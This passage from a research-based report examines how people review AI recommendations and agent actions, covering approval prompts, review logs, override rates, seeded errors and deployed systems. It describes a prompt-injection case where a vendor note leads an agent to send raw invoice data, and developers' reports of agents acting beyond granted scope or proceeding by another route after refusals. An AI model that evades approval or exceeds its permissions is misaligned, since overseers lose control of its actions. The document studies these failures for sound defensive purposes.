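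When the second readers knew who had made the first reading, they corrected 19.1% of its errors, compared with 13.6% when they did not. The paper's abstract attributes this rise to telling them that the first reader was an AI, but the figures in its results pool AI and human first readers. A separate analysis compared the two and found that, after accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI. The second readers were thus more willing to correct a machine than a colleague, contrary to the usual expectation of automation bias.

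This extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's errors. Final accuracy was 80.8% after an AI first reading and 85.0% after a human one, because the AI raised more false alarms. The study had only four second readers and far more cancers than ordinary screening, so it is better evidence that a source label can matter than of the size of the effect.

Screens can also force people to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people, including one that made them wait and one that asked them to decide first. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which suggests that employers who choose the screen their staff like best may choose a poor one.

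### When keeping a record changes the decision

A reviewer may decide differently if they know the organisation will keep the AI's recommendation on file. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in each of four sessions, held at least a month apart. They decided for each image whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

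The first session had no AI. For the other three, the researchers invented a single set of AI results, which were right for 78 images and wrong for 12: eight healthy patients were marked "abnormal" and four cancers "normal". In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would not be saved. In the other two, they were told that the results would be saved, and in the last of these, a box also marked each area the AI had supposedly flagged as suspicious.

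The table gives the error rates for the 12 images with wrong AI results.

| Condition | Cancers missed (4 images) | Unnecessary scans recommended (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made both kinds of error more often when they believed that the AI's result would stay on file. The difference was statistically significant for unnecessary scans (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement will be on record, and that agreeing may seem legally safer. If a radiologist overrules a saved "abnormal" result and is wrong, the patient's lawyer could use the record as evidence.

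The evidence is slight. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists, who suspected the study's purpose and had not noticed the instruction about keeping or deleting results. With five radiologists and eight images, each figure for unnecessary scans rests on 40 readings, so a gap of 5.5 points is about two readings. All six participants also co-wrote the paper, although the researchers told them about the deception only at the end. Nobody faced a real lawsuit, so the effect in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

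The effect of the box is also uncertain. Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes (p = 0.04), even though the four images in question had no box, because the supposed AI had called them normal. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could have contributed, and no session combined a box with deleted results.

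Even at face value, the experiment is a poor argument for deleting the AI's output. Wrong AI results raised the rate of unnecessary scans by 29.1 points when the radiologists expected deletion, and keeping the results added only another 5.5 points. Deletion would also destroy the evidence an investigator needs. A better response is to hold reviewers as accountable for agreeing with the AI as for disagreeing, for instance by asking for reasons in both cases. Bernstein and colleagues did not test that, and their "kept" record contained no information about how carefully the radiologist had looked.

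Being observed might also lead reviewers to reject good recommendations if they fear looking dependent on the machine. *Barriers to AI Adoption* treats workers' concern for their image as a possible obstacle to using AI, and its design lets workers know that the experimenters can track how often they adopt the advice. Whether a record encourages agreement or disagreement could therefore depend on who will read it and what that reader will hold against the reviewer.

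### Approval prompts for AI agents

An AI agent may ask for approval in the middle of a long task, when the fact that matters is several steps back. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so a prompt that describes only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

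In the paper's trial, 80 volunteers each decided 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four prompts, which gave increasing amounts of information, except that the last two contained the same facts. The third prompt listed the history in time order, while the fourth picked out the relevant events and stated their combined effect in words such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

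| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

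Most of the improvement came from showing people the missing facts. Rearranging those facts may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

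Better prompts took longer to answer. At the median times in the trial, a person with 200 approvals a day would need about 54 minutes with the shortest prompt and 1 hour 51 minutes with the last one. An employer that adopts the longer prompt without reducing the queue may lose much of the benefit. People also approved slightly fewer harmless requests as the prompts grew longer.

The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work than in the trial, so people would have less reason to stay alert. The statements of consequence were always correct in the trial, but in a separate test without human participants, the software that produces them missed or could not classify 13 of 120 violations. Nobody has yet tested in this trial's setting whether people notice a false or incomplete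 statement. The researchers cite a related warning from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), whose interface helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but increased their false confidence.

Prompts also differ in how much they let a person authorise at once. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to call external tools. The usual prompt offers "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", and the last choice can cover every later use of the tool. A person who chooses "Always Allow" when an agent asks to search one project folder may therefore let it search the whole computer. The researchers' alternative, ConLeash, offers narrower permissions, such as searches within one folder, and asks again if the agent goes beyond them.

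Sixteen people tried both prompts, completing three tasks with each. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and its median rating for informed consent was 5 out of 5, against 4 for the usual prompt. These results show that people will use narrower permissions if a prompt offers them. They do not show that people refused more harmful requests or were better informed, because the ratings measure only how informed people felt.

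Before the experiment, only 3 of the 16 said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. Their restraint with the usual prompt may therefore be due more to the laboratory setting than to their habits.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions, in which agents had gone beyond the user's earlier permission 291 times. Under "Always Allow", the software would not have asked the user about any of these actions. ConLeash detected 278 of them. The researchers used ConLeash's own definition of going too far, which favours their tool. But the lack of prompts under "Always Allow" follows directly from how it works. An audit trail that recorded each of those actions as "approved by user" would be misleading.

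### Six ways a screen can blind an approver

The experiments above support some common criticisms of approval screens much better than others. The table separates the criticisms they tested from those that are only plausible.

| Feature | Example | Support from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The prompt leaves out the user's original restriction | Yes: supplying missing facts cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5% |
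| Truncation | The screen cuts off the end of a long file path | Not tested |
| Defaults | The software has already selected "Confirm refusal" | Not tested |
| Order | The decisive event is the ninth entry in a log | Weak: rearranging the same facts may help, but the interval includes no effect |
| Batching | One click approves 40 cases or all later uses of a tool | Indirect: the replay shows what a broad permission lets through, not how people review a batch |
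| Unequal effort to refuse | Approval takes one click, refusal takes a menu and a written reason | Not tested |

Omission has the best support, and it includes information that reviewers could open but don't. In Chan's experiment, lending officers often left the explanations unopened. Those explanations gave the AI's reasons, though, and people may treat a payslip differently from an explanation that could make an unwelcome truth harder to ignore.

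Truncating text probably has the same effect as omitting it if the missing part is decisive, but it could be worse, because a shortened address or sentence can look complete. The display record should therefore keep the text as it appeared on screen, as well as the full text in the database.

An organisation could roughly test the effect of defaults on real cases by randomly varying which button the software preselects, including none, and comparing the decisions. It should use cases that someone will recheck before the decisions take effect, because if a default does bias reviewers, it will lead to wrong decisions about real people. The organisation could test batch approval in the same way, comparing one approval for 40 cases with 40 separate approvals, provided that reviewers have the same total time.

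A screen's designer can easily make one decision take more effort than another by accident. Solozobov's record format requires reasons only from reviewers who overrule the AI. In their experiment, Lane and colleagues asked screeners to select a failed criterion when they rejected an application, but didn't ask for a reason when they passed one. Rejection took this extra step in all three conditions, so comparing them can't show whether the step made screeners more lenient.

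## Experiments on whether logged behaviour reveals real scrutiny

The loan record shows that the officer kept the bank statements open for 14 seconds, never opened the payslips and picked a reason from a list. Researchers can test whether traces like these distinguish careful review from cursory review. They plant an error, log what people do, and compare the logs of those who found it with those of people who missed it.

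### Three measures of oversight

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, 216 in all. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function straight into the participant's file. The participant could read the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent or edit the result. The work had to pass automated checks before handover, and participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

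A third of the tasks had correct code. Another third had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the rest, the checks failed and a comment named the problem. The silent defects most closely resemble a wrong recommendation that looks fine on an approval screen. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done and then completed three more.

The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight:

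- **perceived oversight**, which is how people rate their own checking, in this case their confidence that the solution met every requirement and their thoroughness, each out of 5;
- **behavioural oversight**, which is what they visibly do to find evidence, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent;
- **effective oversight**, which is whether they find and fix the planted defect.

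An organisation can log the first two in ordinary work, but it can measure the third only if someone knows the right answer. The question is therefore how well the first two predict the third. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable outcome.

### Confidence, time and pauses

Confidence hardly predicted success. Participants gave a confidence rating for 43 of the defects they missed, and 34 of those ratings (79%) were 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for defects they fixed than for those they missed (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). An investigator would therefore learn little from a box that reviewers tick to say they are satisfied.

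Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing checks by the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. People who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than those who gave themselves low ratings. The ratings also had no consequences for participants, whereas an employee whose manager reads them has good reason to enter 5 every time.

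Time was the strongest signal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this gap probably arose because participants who found the defect then had to repair the code and test it again. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a recommendation may need several minutes to write the reasons, so the time logged for rejected cases is a poor benchmark for how long a careful approval should take.

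Participants also spent more of the task without typing when they caught a defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%). Typing speed and cursor movement did not differ reliably. The researchers suggest that people were reading or reasoning during the pauses. If so, a manager who counted clicks and keystrokes would have mistaken the better reviewers for idle ones. But a pause can also mean that nobody is looking. In interviews before the experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

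Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. In the pooled data, people who caught defects moved their eyes between points less often. But among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, gaze settled on a point more often for the defect they caught. The watch's measures did not reliably distinguish caught from missed defects, and the glasses' pulse readings were too noisy to use. On this evidence, an employer would gain little from such intrusive monitoring.

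### Checks that could not expose the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant got towards finding the silent defect:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Total (71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
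| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

If the log had recorded only that the participant made an additional check, 92% of these tasks would have looked properly supervised. Many of the checks were too general to help. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work might not have revealed this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

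The loan officer's 14 seconds with the bank statements were a similarly unhelpful check, because only the payslips could have exposed the model's mistake.

Participants made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but they fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. An organisation that only counted checks would have missed this improvement. Participants seem to have targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better in the second round, although the statistical evidence is clear only for recognising and fixing defects.

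To judge whether a check was relevant, an analyst needs its content: the input someone tried, the page they opened or the question they asked. The work also takes judgement. Two researchers independently coded a sample of the actions and agreed on 75% of them. They also knew what the defect was, as investigators often do after an incident, but a supervisor watching a live queue does not.

A low catch rate may reflect a lack of skill rather than carelessness. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Some beginners may have examined the code closely but been unable to evaluate it.

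Attention may also vary from one case to the next. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a reviewer's alertness just after catching an error is weak evidence of how carefully they reviewed the next day's cases.

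The researchers are cautious about generalising their results because the tasks were short, the defects were planted, and the agent behaved as the experiment required. Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects they chose. They do not regard logged behaviour as a direct measure of thought, and they did not show that software could detect lapses as they happen. People also differed so much that the researchers doubt a single threshold would suit everyone.

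### Review time and acceptance in other settings

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested similar signals on much smaller decisions. Their software, Clover, suggested single lines of code to 55 students, who could press Tab to accept them. Unknown to the students, it occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that counted down when the student needed to count up. Accepting one of these lines counted as failing an attention check.

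Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more attention checks (a correlation of 0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1). This correlation is partly built in, because students failed a check by accepting a wrong suggestion, so anyone who accepted everything would fail every check. Passing doesn't show scrutiny either, since a student who ignored every suggestion would pass every check without assessing any of them.

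The time between seeing a suggestion and reacting to it was a weaker signal. Students who took longer failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation was only −0.26, which is borderline statistically significant with 55 people. According to the paper's discussion section, slower students also did slightly better on the programming task, but its results section gives a weak correlation in the opposite direction. Hutchison and colleagues point out that a quick reaction may come from an experienced programmer who recognises a bad line at once.

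Their timer also stopped at the student's first response, although students often edited a suggestion immediately after accepting it. Each student did this about 18 times on average, roughly as often as they accepted a suggestion and left it unchanged. Similarly, if a reviewer approves a draft letter in order to edit it, a log that stops at the approval will miss the review.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) analysed response times for 1.2 million pop-up alerts shown to clinicians at Duke University's health system in 2015 and 2016. Clinicians closed 67% of alerts about inpatients in under three seconds. The researchers suspect that many responses under two seconds were habitual, but could not rule out that clinicians had recognised a familiar alert and made a proper decision in that time. They also had no data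 on whether longer viewing led to better care.

The design of the alert also affected how long clinicians took to respond. For inpatients, they took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an alert with a click, but 7.1 seconds when they had to type a reply or choose one from a menu. Some of the extra time was spent filling in the form. An organisation that adds a compulsory reasons box will therefore record longer reviews even if nobody thinks harder, so review times from before and after a change to the screen are not directly comparable.

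A minimum viewing time also makes the log less informative. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about listings from the German market, recorded how long participants spent on each page but made them stay for at least 20 seconds. Someone who read for 20 seconds therefore looks the same in the log as someone who was ready to leave after three.

Review time is most useful when it is too short for the reviewer to have read the file. At 240 words a minute, a 3,000-word file takes over 12 minutes to read, so a reviewer who had it open for four seconds and had no other access to it did not read it.

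For language models that answer questions, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends also tracking whether users click on the sources and ask follow-up questions. A person who relies heavily on the answers but rarely checks them may be relying too much, even if the usual measures look good. The silent defects suggest that the log should also identify which source the person opened, because only some of the sources may be relevant to the error.

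### What an override rate measures

An override rate shows how often people reject an AI's advice, but not whether they were right to reject it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* distinguishes four outcomes: following correct advice, following incorrect advice, rejecting incorrect advice (a corrective override) and rejecting correct advice (a detrimental override). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, similarly treats accepting incorrect advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. Applying any of these categories requires knowing the correct answer.

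Medical research often doesn't report whether overrides were appropriate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. The term "override" also needs care, because in this literature it usually means that a clinician dismissed a warning, so a high rate may indicate inattention, whereas with AI recommendations a low rate may.

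People can dismiss a warning for many legitimate reasons. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists several, including duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical decisions, and advises managers not to rely on a single override rate.

No acceptance rate is normal for every system, but *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) describes two ways researchers identify excessive reliance. They check whether people accept more recommendations than the system gets right, or whether people accept wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The first test needs only two totals, but a reviewer can pass it by luck. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 5% of cases at random has an acceptance rate equal to the model's accuracy but still accepts 95% of its errors.

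Ray and colleagues propose instead that a hospital look for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. This needs no universal threshold, and it fits the finding that self-ratings are informative mainly when compared within one person. However, a reviewer who was already approving everything when the baseline began would show no decline.

### How surprising is a run without overrides?

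Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a theoretical article on AI in software security, argues that an operator who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work. That is too strict, because it depends on how many errors the operator should have met. Suppose a share e of recommendations is wrong, and a reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. The chance of seeing no override in n cases is:

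P = (1 − e × c)ⁿ

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, the chance of an override in any one case is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Over 400 cases, we would expect ten overrides. The chance of seeing none is 0.975^400, or about 4 in 100,000, and the chance of seeing three or fewer is only about 1%.

The result changes greatly with the accuracy of the model:

| Recommendations that are wrong | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance of no override in 400 cases | Cases needed before that chance falls below 5% |
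|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.004% | 119 |
| 5% | 10% | 13% | 598 |
| 1% | 50% | 13% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 82% | 5,990 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 67% | 2,995 |

The second and third rows give identical results for different tools and reviewers. In the last row, the reviewer catches every error but will most likely have no overrides. When the model is very accurate, investigators therefore can't tell from a low override rate alone whether the reviewer scrutinised its outputs.

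The calculation requires an error rate, which, as with calibration, should come from an independent recheck instead of a count of approvals. The rate also needs a margin of error. If a recheck finds 10 errors in 200 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2.5%, which would raise the chance of no override from 0.004% to about 0.7%. The rate must also apply to the reviewer's own cases. If the bank sends difficult loans to senior officers, a junior officer's queue may contain far fewer errors than average.

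The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and errors often are not. Suppose one faulty template for reading payslips caused all 20 expected errors, and the officer was equally likely to understand the fault and catch all 20 or to not understand it and catch none. The chance of no override would then be 50%, not 4 in 100,000. An analyst should check whether the known errors share a cause before using the formula. Ignoring mistaken rejections is less serious, because a reviewer who sometimes rejects good recommendations is even less likely to go 400 cases without an override.

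The figure of 4 in 100,000 is the chance of such a run if the reviewer catches half of the errors, not the probability that the reviewer was careful. A reviewer who catches only one error in 20 would have a 37% chance of the same run. The run is therefore strong evidence against a 50% catch rate, but investigators can't tell from it why the rate was low. The screen may have hidden the decisive facts, or the employer may have punished people who refused.

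A bank that applies the test to many officers will also find some runs without an override by chance. If 100 officers each catch half the errors of a model that is wrong 1% of the time, about 13 of them will have no overrides in 400 cases. And since the test covers a whole run of decisions, it can't show whether an officer assessed any particular loan.

### Seeded errors at airports

Seeded errors overcome the main weakness of the override rate, because the organisation decides how many errors a reviewer sees. If a reviewer normally catches half, the chance of missing ten independent seeded errors in a row is about 1 in 1,000, however accurate the model is. Measuring the catch rate precisely takes more seeded errors, because a reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere between 27% and 73%.

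Airports have long used this method. Threat image projection software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener spots them, and gives the screener feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

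The planted images do not always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a knife that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats placed in bags. A high detection rate may therefore partly measure skill at spotting the software's mistakes. Screeners who look for those flaws may also pay less attention to real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since most images looked realistic.

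For AI recommendations, the most realistic errors to seed are probably ones the model made and someone later corrected. Invented errors may be easier to catch. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference by dividing the rate at which a reviewer misses the model's own errors by the rate at which they miss errors from an independent source. If an officer misses 20% of the seeded errors but a later recheck shows that they missed 60% of the model's, the ratio is 3, and the seeded test overstated the officer's performance. The model's own errors may be harder to see because a person who reads its explanation tends to adopt its assumptions. Ghanem reports no new measurements.

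The number of seeded errors also matters, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. An officer who catches nine out of ten errors in a test batch with many errors could therefore do much worse in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

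Seeding, or adding planted cases, is better supported as a way to measure scrutiny than as a way to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not increase cancer detection compared with having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that earlier researchers tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. These bursts also increased false alarms, which in lending could mean overruling good recommendations.

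The organisation also has to keep and use the results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found in 2016 that between fiscal years 2009 and 2014 some airports had not reported required data on screeners' ability to find prohibited items, partly because software could not upload the results automatically. Lenders and employers also need software that identifies a seeded case and stops the decision before it takes effect. Otherwise, a test of the officer could lead to a real applicant being refused a loan.

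### When staff learn what the log measures

None of these experiments tied anyone's pay or job to review time, clicks or written reasons. Once an employer sets targets for such signals, staff can produce them without carefully reviewing the decisions, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

A minimum review time is the easiest target to meet, because a reviewer can open a case, look at a phone and click "approve" when the timer ends. Even reviewers who spend the time on the case may not catch more errors, since forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the methods that failed to improve the detection of rare targets.

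Compulsory reasons may lose their value in a similar way. When Duke introduced an alert asking clinicians to explain their response to a patient's high blood pressure, the median time they took fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 in the third, and stayed there. Elias and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Clinicians may have learned the form or settled on a habitual answer, and the times alone aren't enough to tell which.

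For each signal, the table lists some ways to game it and a pattern that might reveal the gaming. These are inferences that the experiments above did not test.

| Signal | How staff could game it | Pattern that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Leave the case open and wait | Many approvals just after the minimum time |
| Documents opened | Open and close every document | The same few seconds on a one-page letter and a 40-page report |
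| Written reasons | Paste a stock sentence | Identical wording in unlike cases |
| Override rate | Reject a few cases at random | Overrides that a recheck seldom supports |
| Seeded errors caught | Learn what seeds look like, or warn colleagues | Far more success with seeds than with real errors |

Some of these patterns are easy to disguise. A reviewer can ask a language model to write different reasons for every case and use simple software to vary the waiting times. Random overrides also produce a convincing override rate. If 20 of 400 cases contain errors, an officer who rejects ten cases at random has the same override rate as one who catches ten errors, but catches only half an error on average.

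Keeping these data out of performance reviews reduces the incentive, and an employer can still use them to find overloaded teams and badly designed screens. The employer should also keep seeded errors secret and replace them regularly, as Ghanem advises for any set of test cases. An independent recheck of a random sample of decisions is probably the hardest measure to fake. The sample needs to include refusals as well as approvals, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing every applicant they had any doubt about.

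## What approval looks like in deployed systems

Researchers in the experiments knew the right answers because they had planted the errors. Organisations seldom know the right answers in everyday cases, so their logs and interviews rarely show whether staff were right to agree with a system. In one American county, a software fault gave researchers something to compare staff decisions with.

### Wrong risk scores in a child-welfare office

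In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave a risk-scoring tool to the staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the family for investigation. The tool uses public records to predict future harm and displays a score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

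Some time later, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of real values. Some screens had therefore shown wrong scores, though most of these were close to the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each worker had seen with the score recalculated afterwards, using 11,802 calls in which staff had a real choice.

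The comparison required both the displayed score and the recalculated one. Suppose the screen showed an 8 with no label when the model should have produced a 19 with a mandatory label, and the worker screened the family out. If the county had kept only the recalculated score, the worker would seem to have defied a label that was never on the screen. If it had kept only the displayed score, the worker would seem to have agreed with a sound recommendation. Together, the scores show that the worker's decision agreed with an erroneous score. The county also had to save the displayed scores at the time, because the researchers could not reproduce the fault later.

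With both the displayed score and the correct score for each call, De-Arteaga and colleagues could group calls with similar displayed scores by whether the displayed score was correct or wrong. Workers who blindly followed the displayed score would have screened in the same share of each group.

| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory, but should not have been | 57% |
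| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers were particularly good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, they screened in roughly the same share regardless of what was displayed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. They compensated much less clearly for scores that were too high, and only in the highest range.

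Staff investigated 57% of the families who had received the label by mistake, which is not necessarily a poor result. They screened in about 45% of all calls, and a family whose correct score was just below 18 could still have needed a visit.

The recalculated score is the output the model should have given, but it may still be wrong about a child's safety. Social workers' later decisions give it some independent support. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Opening a case is a second professional judgement, though, made only for families whom someone chose to investigate. The recalculation also used some details that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, although the researchers think this mattered less than the fault.

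The conditions favoured the staff, because they could open the original records, which still held the correct information, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. The researchers also inferred scrutiny from patterns in the decisions, so they can say that staff as a group caught many errors, but not whether a given worker looked into a given call.

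Other organisations could use the same method whenever they find a fault. If the bank in the loan example learned that its model had been ignoring scanned payslips, it could rerun the affected cases with the payslips included and compare officers' decisions on loans for which they had seen the same score. It would have to save the original scores before repairing the software.

### How often users approve an agent's commands

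Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic then introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks riskier actions in the user's place. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, gives the figure as 97%.

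Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. As with a low override rate, investigators can't tell from the figure which explanation is right. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became less careful either, because the agent may have proposed better commands or the two samples may have differed.

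Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which makes the reflex explanation more plausible. The same people evidently do say no when they can judge what they are shown. However, users can easily reject a plan because they want something slightly different, so a rejected plan need not contain a mistake. The gap shows that users treat plans and commands differently, but it does not show how many dangerous commands they miss.

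The approval rate also omits every action that never led to a prompt. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that allowed any command or, in practice, almost any. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts left after many users had removed some or all of them.

Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sessions were not a random sample, and a standing rule could have let a harmful command through in a "manual"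 session without anyone seeing it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode. Still, the result agrees with a trial Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

### What developers say about their own reviews

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

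- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skim them;
- 31.8% check which file the request names;
- 20.6% approve by default;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

These figures are self-reported rather than logged, so they depend on respondents' memory and self-image. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half reading the requests carefully. People who volunteer for such a survey may also have stronger views on permissions than most. The true share who approve by default could easily be higher than 20.6%.

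The answers are more useful for showing when people pay attention. About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider system privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Interviewees relaxed when prompts became familiar or a deadline was close. One who had three hours to deliver described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. An investigator could check some of these conditions in a decision record, for instance by counting how many similar requests the person had approved that day. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may come from fatigue or pressure.

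Several interviewees approved or refused something and then found that the agent had done more than they intended. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by a different route. The agent may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee could not tell whether it had respected the refusal. A log entry of "denied" is ambiguous in the same way, because the person may have been ruling out one command or the whole approach. The record should specify which.

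Developers do much of their oversight away from the prompt. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues presented at the FAccT conference, distinguishes between setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it in real time, and reviewing the result afterwards. Even with limits in place, developers felt they had little control over how the agent worked. In the survey, half of the respondents set constraints in advance, 69.2% interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 40.2% let it run with little monitoring.

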